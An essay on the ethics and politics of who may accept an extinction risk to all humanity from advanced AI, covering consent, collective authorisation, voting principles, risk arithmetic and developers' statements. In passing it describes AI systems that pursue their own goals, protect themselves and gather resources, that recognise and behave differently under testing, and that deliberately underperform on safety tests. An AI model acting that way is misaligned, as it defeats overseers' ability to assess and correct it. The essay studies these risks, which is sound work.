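# Who may accept a risk to all of humanity from advanced AI

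## What does it mean to accept a risk on behalf of humanity?

Several leaders of the top AI companies have said that the technology they are building could end human life. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case in 2023 interviews as "lights out for all of us." In May of that year, he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI (Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Their companies have continued to build more capable systems. If the warnings are even partly right, a small number of people are making a decision that could kill everyone alive and prevent future generations from existing. Engineers can help estimate this risk, but whether anyone is entitled to accept it, and through what procedure, is a question for ethics and political theory.

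### Why some experts expect the worst, and what numbers they give

Häggström's short case for taking extinction seriously begins with the possibility of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argues that human brains came out of an imperfect evolutionary process, so they are probably nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence, and that if thinking is at bottom information processing, a computer can in principle do it too. He concedes that the timing of superintelligence is open to reasonable debate, though many experts now expect it within years rather than decades.

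Theorists have argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give it reason to protect itself and gather resources. The alignment problem is how to give such a system goals that fit human interests. If engineers don't solve it, the system may pursue its own goals at human expense. Häggström argues that a system could do harm even without a body, because AI agents already act on the internet and a capable one could persuade or hire people to do physical work.

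Governments take the related risk of losing control of AI seriously enough to have commissioned a review of it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. It also finds that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks fears of human extinction from AI are overstated. He expects AI to develop gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, as spam filters keep up with spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the premises of their interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable,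 but they disagree about how fast advanced capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are hardly a sample of expert opinion, but the finding is relevant to who may accept the risk, because anyone who accepts it for other people also has to choose whose forecast to believe on their behalf.

Estimates of the risk are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences whose failures could be counted. According to Häggström, Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview. Häggström judged it to be well into double digits in August 2025. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a much lower figure, about 2 percent, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson doubts that intelligence and goals are as independent as the standard argument requires. He thinks learning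 tends to improve people's aims as well as their means of achieving them, so a brilliant system that never questions a pointless aim is possible but would take some effort to produce.

These figures do not all measure the same event. Aaronson's 2 percent is the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was far more likely, and that the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in its extinction. Amodei's range is for existential risk, which usually includes both extinction, meaning the death of every human being, and a permanent collapse or loss of control that some people survive.

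### Bearing, imposing, accepting and authorising

Häggström asks readers to picture a taxi carrying three members of a family toward a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks them whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

Everyone in the car, including the driver, would bear the risk. The driver would impose it on the others, whether or not they agreed, because his action would expose them to harm. To accept the risk is to decide that the jump may go ahead even though the car might crash. By asking his passengers, the driver leaves that decision to them. If he made the jump without asking, he would accept the risk for them. A passenger who says "do whatever my sister thinks best" authorises her sister to decide, without knowing what the decision will be. The passenger can hand over only her own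 say, so she gives her sister no right to accept the risk for the third passenger.

With advanced AI, eight billion people bear the risk, and developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, impose it. For the most part, developers also accept the risk, by deciding that a model is safe enough to train or release. Their own staff and families would also die in a catastrophe, but that does not mean everyone else has agreed to the risk, just as a driver's presence in the car does not mean the passengers have agreed. People disagree about whether anyone has authorised developers to decide, and a common complaint is that nobody has.

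Permission can take the form of individual consent or collective authorisation. Individual consent is the informed and voluntary agreement of each person exposed to the risk, any of whom could refuse. Surgeons need this consent from their patients, but requiring it from everyone on Earth would give each person a veto. Collective authorisation is permission given for a group through a procedure, such as a vote or a law, that also binds members who disagree. When a town votes to allow a chemical plant, a resident who voted against it has not consented. She still has to live beside the plant, but if the vote was proper, she has less reason to complain than if the company had built it without permission.

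Legitimacy is the right of a person or body to make a decision that others ought to respect. People often confuse it with trust, which is confidence that somebody will decide well. A surgeon whom everyone admires still may not operate on a patient who has refused. Similarly, a developer could be the most careful and best-liked company in the world and still lack the right to accept an extinction risk for others. Legitimacy can also survive a loss of trust, as when a court keeps its right to rule on a case after losing the public's confidence. A clumsy and unpopular legislature might therefore have the right to accept such a risk, at least for its own citizens.

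Accepting a risk on behalf of humanity means deciding for more people than the citizens of one country. A developer's fellow citizens can vote for a government that can bind the developer by law, but foreigners cannot. Since the leading companies are mostly American, that leaves out roughly 96 percent of the people now alive. People not yet born cannot vote anywhere, and extinction would prevent them from ever existing.

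### The all-affected principle

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions benefit, but others get worse storms. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the political theorists Fung and Gray (2024) ask whether the countries that lose would have any claim to a say if the United States were well governed and its people fully supported him.

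The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A precursor appears in Justinian's code of Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle a much-cited modern wording, limited to the decisions of governments. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and he saw almost immediately that it could give people a say in the decisions of other countries' governments. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because of what American politics did to them.

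The philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it before it has voters, so something other than a vote must settle membership. He bases membership on interlocking interests. Nationality and territory are rough stand-ins for these, since neighbours' interests usually interlock.

Giving a vote only to those whom a decision *actually* affects is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. Goodin instead includes everyone whom the decision could *possibly* affect, meaning anyone whose position would change from the status quo under any of the available outcomes. Since almost anything might come up for decision, he concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".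 He considers this unachievable and suggests, as the best available substitute, a globally agreed body of law under which outsiders could claim compensation.

The wide version of the principle fits extinction risk unusually well. A worldwide vote on a fishing quota looks absurd because most people have so little at stake, but extinction would kill everyone. The distinction between actual and possible effects also matters more than usual. If a rule counted only actual deaths, people would get a say on this ground only if a dangerous model killed them, and then they could not use it. Goodin's substitute, compensation, would not work here because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive it.

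Supporters of the all-affected principle disagree about how much say each person should get. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a person's vote should count for more the more a decision affects them, because people should as far as possible be authors of their own lives. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the issues that concern them. The two schemes would distribute votes differently on most decisions. They would differ much less on a decision that put everyone's life at risk, but some difference would remain because a young person has more years to lose than an old one, and someone with an incurable disease may have more to gain from what AI could discover.

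Some people reject the principle and hold that the vote belongs to those who are subject to the law, a view Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) examine in *Enfranchising all subjected*. On a narrow reading of this view, a Kenyan whom American AI law does not bind has no claim to vote on it, however dangerous the systems it allows. Goodin replies in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the view also extends the vote to people abroad, because states now claim that their laws bind foreigners who plan terrorism or counterfeit those states' currency.

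Ben Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that democracy is about people acting together, and that some beings with interests are not agents. He would rather limit what a group may do to others, just as the duty not to injure others limits each individual, than give everyone affected a vote. If he is right, then before asking who should vote on an AI system, we may need to ask whether any electorate has the right to expose outsiders to the risk of extinction.

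### What the arithmetic shows

A one-in-a-million chance sounds like something a sensible person ignores. Häggström multiplies it by the world's population:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which is the average over many imagined repetitions. In reality either everyone dies or no one does, but the average lets us compare the risk with other things people do. Häggström calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At a 2 percent chance, the expected toll is 160 million.

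Häggström does not treat the sum as decisive, because multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss can produce conclusions that nobody could live by. Pascal's wager has the same difficulty, since the possibility of infinite reward outweighs everything else. Counting future people makes the problem worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10,000 trillion possible future humans, the one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected lives lost. On Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling space, even a probability of one in 10³⁰ amounts to trillions, and Häggström reckons that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He prefers to leave the far future out of the argument about AI, since the people now alive are reason enough for caution.

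The other calculation concerns repetition. Suppose a developer decides that 2 percent is tolerable for one release. The same reasoning would then apply to the next model, and to each of its competitors' models. If every release carries a fresh 2 percent, the chance that humanity survives all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself once per release:

| Releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
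| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | about 18% |
| 35 | about 51% |
| 100 | about 87% |

If each release carries a 2 percent risk, the cumulative risk passes one half at the thirty-fifth release (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total risk of all 35 releases to 2 percent, each would have to carry a risk below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current alignment methods work at all, then thirty-four safe releases are some evidence that the next will be safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. Counting releases also leaves out the period when developers run a model internally before the public sees it, which Häggström notes is itself a kind of deployment. The table still shows why it matters exactly what a person has agreed to, because someone who accepts one 2 percent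 risk has not accepted thirty-five of them, or the same risk from five companies at once.

### The Faust parameter

The 2 percent in that example comes from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), which defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept for everybody to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson said his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger, and about two weeks later, in early March, he explained that he had not meant it as one. He gave a separate estimate of the probability of extinction, also 2 percent, only then, when pressed.

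Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the extinction probability below which a person would not consider the danger reason enough to halt AI development. Under this definition, the benefit includes any help AI might give against other threats to humanity. He declines to give his own number, but says it is far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the risk he thinks developers are now taking.

A Faust parameter is useful for getting people to state how much risk they would tolerate, but it doesn't give them anyone else's permission to take that risk. Aaronson would accept a risk of 0.02 in exchange for something he wants very badly, the proof of a theorem or a true theory of quantum gravity. A farmer with three children may want it far less. Even if a neighbour wants it just as much, Aaronson's willingness to risk his own life gives him no authority to risk hers, and he did not claim that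 it did.

Asking everyone the highest risk they would accept would not remove the difficulty, because some would answer 10 percent and others zero. If governments adopted the median as a risk threshold, a stated level beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards, the threshold would permit a higher risk than about half the world had said they would accept. That might still be a fair way to decide, but it would be collective authorisation, and it would need a body with the right to conduct the survey and to bind those who had answered zero.

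## What is the complaint that nobody voted for this?

Sam Altman made the complaint himself in 2016, early in OpenAI's history. He told the *New Yorker* that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" He said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board.

OpenAI never held such an election, and Altman's idea changed. In a later interview that The New Atlantis quotes, he said that "society" should decide what AI may do. He imagined major governments and trusted international institutions sending representatives, rather than the public electing them, to write a governing document for developers to follow. When OpenAI announced a safety committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the 2016 remark with the announcement in *Sam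 Altman, then and now* and asked what had happened to the wide swaths of the world.

Other people have since made the complaint in more general terms. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, argued in a 2024 essay that the public is entitled to answer broad questions about AI, such as whether some kinds should exist at all, though it should not write the details of policy. She conceded that inventors have rarely asked permission, but argued that the printing press and the telegraph never threatened to wipe out humanity, and that governments negotiated treaties on weapons that might. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says that six people are deciding for eight billion.

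Häggström observes that the taxi driver at the drawbridge at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. He adds that the companies' plans would upend the labour market and much of society even if nobody died, so going ahead without clear democratic consent looks unjust however small the extinction risk is.

The philosopher Émile Torres uses a harsher word in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it, and Torres thinks they should treat AI companies the same way. Torres also accuses Altman of lying in 2016 by promising OpenAI board seats to people from every region of the world. The quoted remark is weaker than that, because it describes a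 plan for "a new governance board" without specifying the board's powers. Still, the plan was never carried out, and the current OpenAI directors Torres lists are mostly executives and former executives, along with a retired American general and a computer scientist.

By September 2026, people on both the American left and right were making this complaint. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, spoke one after the other at a Washington conference on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. Sanders said that "the people of this country must make the decisions about AI", and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. His wording leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere. Six days later, at Riverside Church in New York, he told the billionaires that the world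 "belongs to all of us", according to Common Dreams' *In Riverside Church Address, Sanders Warns 'Dangerous Global Oligarchy' Threatens Humanity*. He also called for a treaty between the United States and China, but that would still leave most of the world without a say.

### "Who elected you and Sam Altman?"

The best-known version of the complaint comes from an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, in which Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei that nobody had voted for such a massive change to society. Amodei agreed and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, and Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

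CBS broadcast the interview on Sunday 16 November 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, first reported the exchange for Fortune the next day, and Quartz noted that it had aired on Sunday evening. When a clip circulated again in late November 2026, the conservative site Townhall mistook it for a new interview. Anthropic's valuation confirms the earlier date, because CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* put it at $183 billion, a fraction of what the company was worth a year later.

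Amodei gave his discomfort as a reason for regulating AI, which he said he had always favoured. His answer to Cooper concedes less than it seems to, because people can have the right to decide without being elected. Heads of central banks and, in most countries, judges are unelected, but they can have that right because a law gives them the job, limits it and sets out how they can lose it. The complaint that "nobody voted for this" can mean any of four claims, and a remedy for one can leave the other three unresolved.

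### No individual agreed

This claim is about individual consent, and it is true of almost everyone, because almost no one exposed to the risk has consented to it. Some people reply that the public consents by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Samuel answers that few of those users know the costs, that many feel they would fall behind at work without the tools, and that wanting a chatbot is different from wanting a machine that surpasses humans. A simpler answer is that billions of people have never used these products and face the same extinction risk.

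Requiring everyone's informed consent would give every person on Earth a veto. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a procedure without a right to opt out should not be called "informed consent". Häggström concludes that this medical idea fits large engineering projects badly, since applying it strictly would have prevented most of the technical progress that made societies rich.

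The claim that nobody voted for this is true of AI, but also of motorways and power stations. A critic who relies on it alone has to explain why a risk of extinction is different. One possible reason is that a person can move away from a power station but not from a risk to all of humanity.

### No group authorised it

The complaint that nobody voted for this is about collective authorisation. It is true if no body with the right to bind its members has decided, through a proper procedure, that developers may go ahead despite the risk.

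The best argument against the claim is that an elected government has looked at the danger and authorised the developers by choosing to leave them alone. They are acting legally. Congress could restrict them, but at the time of the *60 Minutes* interview it had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, and Trump has called the warnings a "hoax".

How convincing that is depends on whether silence counts as a decision. If Congress had voted on whether to permit a stated level of extinction risk, a citizen on the losing side would have been outvoted. When Congress passes nothing, she cannot tell whether it approved the risk, disbelieved the warnings or never considered the subject. Häggström would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed. That seems too demanding, since few laws in any democracy rest on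 an election fought over their subject. An explicit act of Congress would probably be enough for Americans, but not for the other 96 percent of humanity.

Developers have run consultations of their own. Anthropic, working with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide its model, Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses this as dressed-up market research, because the company chose whether and how to use the answers, and because it asked people how they would adjust the model but not whether it should exist. The second objection seems right, whatever one thinks of the company's motive, because advising on how a model should behave does not authorise anyone to risk extinction by building its successors.

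Amodei accepts part of this. In September 2026 another CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some form of oversight or joint governance by a group of democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Anthropic was still building more capable models at the time.

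### No one can remove or punish the deciders

In the Indian Express article *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa point to an "accountability gap". Voters can remove a government and citizens can challenge a law, but outsiders have much less influence over how fast the companies decide to proceed. This claim is separate from the one about authorisation. For example, a dictator might win a fair election and then abolish elections, in which case people authorised him but can no longer remove him.

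OpenAI once had a board that seemed able to remove its chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explains that the company's charter required its directors to represent the interests of "humanity" rather than those of investors, who had no seats. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They never clearly explained why, though they may have thought he was pursuing new products with too little concern for safety. Within five days OpenAI had reinstated him and restructured the board, and Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that the new directors were more favourable to him. Without a clear explanation from the directors, the episode is poor evidence about whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, but it is better evidence that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal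 last.

Townhall replies that Altman and Amodei do answer to somebody, because the market punishes bad risks and the government regulates the effects of what companies build. Taken literally, the claim that no one can punish them is false, since customers can leave, courts can award damages and Congress can pass laws. But a customer who cancels a subscription is still exposed to the extinction risk. Courts and markets also mostly act after harm has occurred, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

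To satisfy this claim, an outside body would need the power to stop a developer before a disaster and to punish smaller failures while there is still time to learn from them. Amodei proposed something close to that on 30 November 2026. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he asked for a federal law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that proved too dangerous.

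The same essay shows how such decisions are made without such a law. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met, and nobody outside the company can overrule its decision.

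### The people who gain most do not bear most of the risk

Bannon told the Washington conference that AI companies would go to the American people for bailouts and keep the upside for themselves. With ordinary business losses, one group can collect the profit while another pays for the failure. But extinction would kill Amodei along with everyone else, so nobody bears a larger risk of it than he does. The complaint has to be that others bear the same risk in return for much less.

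An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a person gains G if advanced AI goes well and loses L if it kills everyone, and let p be the probability of extinction. The gamble benefits that person on average when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means when p is below G ÷ (G + L). If L is 100 for everybody, then by this standard someone who stands to gain 1 should refuse any risk above about 1 percent, while someone who stands to gain 25 should accept anything up to 20 percent. A careful and sincere founder could therefore accept a risk that would be a bad gamble for most other people. Having his own life at stake makes him cautious, but less cautious than they would want.

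Whether the claim is true depends on what form the gains take. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and its market value later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is about $160 each. If shares were the main benefit, the imbalance would be enormous. But Amodei also hopes that AI will help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and perhaps double the human lifespan. A dying patient with no shares might gain more from that than a healthy billionaire. Torres instead expects an elite to transform itself and leave the rest behind, and nobody can yet say who is right.

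Rules made in advance about who owns the companies or who gets the medicines could satisfy this claim, but they would not amount to permission to take the risk. If a man bets your house at a casino without asking you, his offer to split the winnings does not mean you agreed to the bet.

### What a referendum would settle

The obvious remedy for the complaint that nobody voted for this is to hold a vote. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a summit in Delhi that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". *Crossed Wires*, a column in South Africa's *Daily Maverick*, called for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

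Suppose that in a fair worldwide vote, 60 percent approved building superintelligence at a stated level of risk. Humanity would then have authorised the risk, if a worldwide majority has the right to bind a minority in a matter of life and death. The other 40 percent, or 3.2 billion people in a world of eight billion, would still not have agreed. The same executives would run the same companies, and a mandate might make them harder to dismiss. Their shareholders would still collect the profits.

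The elected board that Altman described in 2016 might have done more. If it could have dismissed him, it would have answered the complaint about removal as well as the one about authorisation. The complaints about individual refusals and the division of the gains would still have been unanswered.

A referendum also needs someone to write the question. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) criticise the people who would probably write it. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group has shaped the study of human extinction around its own moral outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines hopes for a technologically transformed humanity with the view that the number and welfare of people in the far future should dominate moral choices. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic to tie a subject that concerns everyone to beliefs that few people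 hold.

Their criticism matters in practice for a ballot. Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under this definition, a healthy and peaceful world that permanently gave up advanced technology might count as an existential catastrophe. Voters given this definition would be told that refusing superintelligence was itself an existential risk, though many of them might consider the result a perfectly good future. Loose definitions can also overstate the danger from AI. Torres writes that Amodei sees a 25 percent chance of AI killing everyone, but Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10 to 25 percent was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which people might survive.

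The probability of extinction is still not a matter for voting. Seismologists are an unrepresentative group too, but that is no reason to elect them. The criticism applies where a forecast includes a judgement about which futures are worth having. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the analysis of how humanity might die out from the ethics of whether and why that would be bad. They also want a more diverse field and democratic control over the policies it recommends. On their view, a worldwide vote would need that separation before the campaign began, and researchers from outside the AI companies and their intellectual circle would need to help explain the risk to voters.

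## Does building advanced AI need anyone's permission?

A worldwide vote would be pointless if developers never needed permission. Nobody held a vote on the steam engine, and hardly anyone thinks its inventors wronged the public by not asking. Defenders of AI developers make several arguments of this kind. Most of these arguments are sound for most technologies, but the question is whether they still hold for one that could kill everyone.

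### Earlier technologies never went to a vote

On 30 November 2026 Townhall argued that fear tends to outweigh everything else, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It added that most people cannot picture what does not yet exist, as in the remark, doubtfully credited to Henry Ford, that his customers would have asked for faster horses. A vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent, and an economy depends on competent decisions. One could add that the people who lose most from a ban on a new technology are often too young to vote on it.

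Permission can come from a regulator, without a public vote on each invention. In most countries a company cannot sell a new medicine or carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator approves it. An elected legislature wrote these rules and can change them, and both industries have kept inventing. A critic writing in the magazine Persuasion thinks the extinction scenario is a fantasy, but still compares AI with railways, aviation and nuclear energy, and wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

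Voters have also sometimes decided whether to use a new technology. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of about one percentage point, against opening a finished nuclear power station on the Danube. Scientists have paused research too. In the 1970s the biologists behind the Asilomar conference in California suspended certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while they worked out safeguards. Genetic engineering still became a large industry.

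The bigger problem with the historical argument is that societies made older technologies safe by learning from failures they survived. Steam boilers exploded and killed people, for example, and societies responded with inspection laws. That method does not work for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no survivors. The historical record is also biased, because if an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it.

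Townhall itself says voters should decide who gets power and what limits apply to it. That principle seems to cover the power to expose eight billion people to a risk of death.

### People already choose AI by using it

Townhall calls the free market "a different form of democracy", in which even the richest entrepreneurs find out whether people want what they are making. On this view, the public has been voting for AI by paying for it, whatever people tell pollsters. Purchases are often better evidence of what people want than survey answers, because answering a survey costs nothing.

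The demand is real. The writer Andy Masley notes in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and that people report more help than harm from AI in most of the things they use it for. He also notes that Americans think AI is more likely to make society worse. These views are consistent. Suppose a teacher saves an hour a day with a chatbot and also believes that the race to superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If she cancels her subscription, she loses the hour and barely changes the risk. So she keeps paying, and millions of other users could reason the same way even if they all wanted the race to stop.

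A person who subscribes to a chatbot thinks it is worth the price, but her subscription does not show that she accepts the extinction risk, because nobody offered her a choice about that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Some of them presumably use chatbots. Even if every user had given informed agreement, it would not cover the people who have never used a chatbot.

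Investors punish many bad risks, as Townhall argues, by selling their shares or betting against the company when they foresee a failure. But nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction, so share prices can't reflect that risk.

### Majorities should not control what other people build

Masley worries that people who call AI undemocratic often have a bad idea of democracy in mind. He calls it homogenising democracy, which assumes that the majority already holds the true values and pushes everyone else to adopt them. In what he calls pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs control how their government treats them, but no group may force its vision of a good life on the rest.

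Masley imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town votes on everything anyone builds, it will probably reject the mosque, because most voters think it belongs to a false religion. He then asks whether a product should exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. Homogenising democracy would get rid of it. He sees the same impulse in people who campaign against data centres and insist that nobody is asking for AI.

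This is a good argument against banning chatbots just because most people find them ugly or think their users are lazy. Masley does not extend it to the risk of extinction. He says he is very worried that AI could impose "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for", and thinks citizens would slow or stop AI development if they could. He compares this with nuclear weapons, arguing that people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own them. He has no interest in the Taliban's views on how a chatbot should behave, but says he would revisit the question if AI came to run all of society.

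A mosque may offend the neighbours but does not endanger them, whereas the neighbour in Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* experiments with combustible chemicals. Nobody would call the other residents intolerant for stopping him. Masley warns, with some reason, that people stretch the idea of harm to cover whatever they dislike, and says that most of the alarming stories about data centres prove unfounded when examined. So somebody has to show that the danger is real before a majority may stop anyone.

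Pluralism is also a problem for developers. The Muslims in Masley's town ask their neighbours to put up with a building, while a developer racing toward superintelligence asks Catholics, Muslims and atheists everywhere to risk their lives for one contested idea of a good future. If 80 percent of a town may not impose its vision on 10 percent, it is hard to see why a few companies may impose theirs on the world.

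### The risk is negligible or imaginary

According to the negligible-risk argument, a small enough risk needs no one's permission. Almost everyone accepts some version of this, because requiring permission for every conceivable danger would stop people from lighting a stove. Even Häggström would let his taxi driver try a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the car.

Some sceptics go further and deny that the risk from AI is real. The critic in Persuasion argues that intelligence comes in many forms and cannot be measured on one scale, so it makes little sense to speak of machines surpassing human intelligence. He adds that programs have long helped to write other programs, and that nearly every process of improvement eventually levels off. He calls it preposterous that a machine would develop its own goals and decide to exterminate people, and thinks AI is much more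 likely to save humanity, for example by designing vaccines or helping to deal with an asteroid.

These points are weaker than they look. Improvement may level off, but possibly far beyond human ability. A system that can break into computers and manipulate people is dangerous whether or not anyone can give it a single intelligence score. Häggström cites laboratory experiments and real cases in which current models behaved in misaligned ways despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These cases fall far short of extermination, but they make "preposterous" too strong a word. AI could be much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it and still have a 5 percent chance of destroying it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

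The sceptics may be right, but the negligible-risk argument works only if they are almost certainly right. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that the risk is zero and give a 1 percent chance to the view that it is 5 percent. Your overall estimate is then 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which for eight billion people comes to 4 million expected deaths. To get the estimate down to one in a billion, you would have to think there was only a one in 50 million chance that the 5 percent view is right.

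Few people could justify that much confidence, given who disagrees with them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

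These numbers are judgments, not measurements, and they depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before the speakers began, no doubt partly because worried people go to such events. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The models learned from human writing, so their answers provide little independent check.

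It therefore matters who decides that the risk is negligible. Developers know their systems best, but a developer that decides this about its own model exempts itself from needing permission. Häggström argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. He doubts that they can do so at present, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deliberately underperform on them. Drug regulation divides the work sensibly, with the manufacturer supplying the evidence and a public body that does not profit from the drug deciding whether it is good enough.

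Someone can doubt that extinction is near and still think that developers need permission. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) did not think that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and they expected most of the experts who had signed a statement calling it one to agree that runaway AI was a long way off. They argued that if the industry leaders who had signed really feared that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all.

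### Not building also costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, delaying it also exposes people to deaths they never agreed to. Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he says that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

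His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies immediately. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

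(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The limit depends on how much AI would extend life. If it added only 20 years on average, the same reasoning would put the limit at 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk and people continue to die. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that would take a little over nine years. Starting from 5 percent, it is best to launch at once. Versions of the formula that also account for risk aversion and for people caring less about the distant future mostly give somewhat longer delays.

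The formula probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. But his model derives a constant death rate from an average of 40 remaining years of life, which gives 2.5 percent a year, about three times as high. Using 0.8 percent instead lowers the recommended launch risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent. This correction is rough because death rates will rise as the world's population ages, but it shows how much the answer depends on one simplification.

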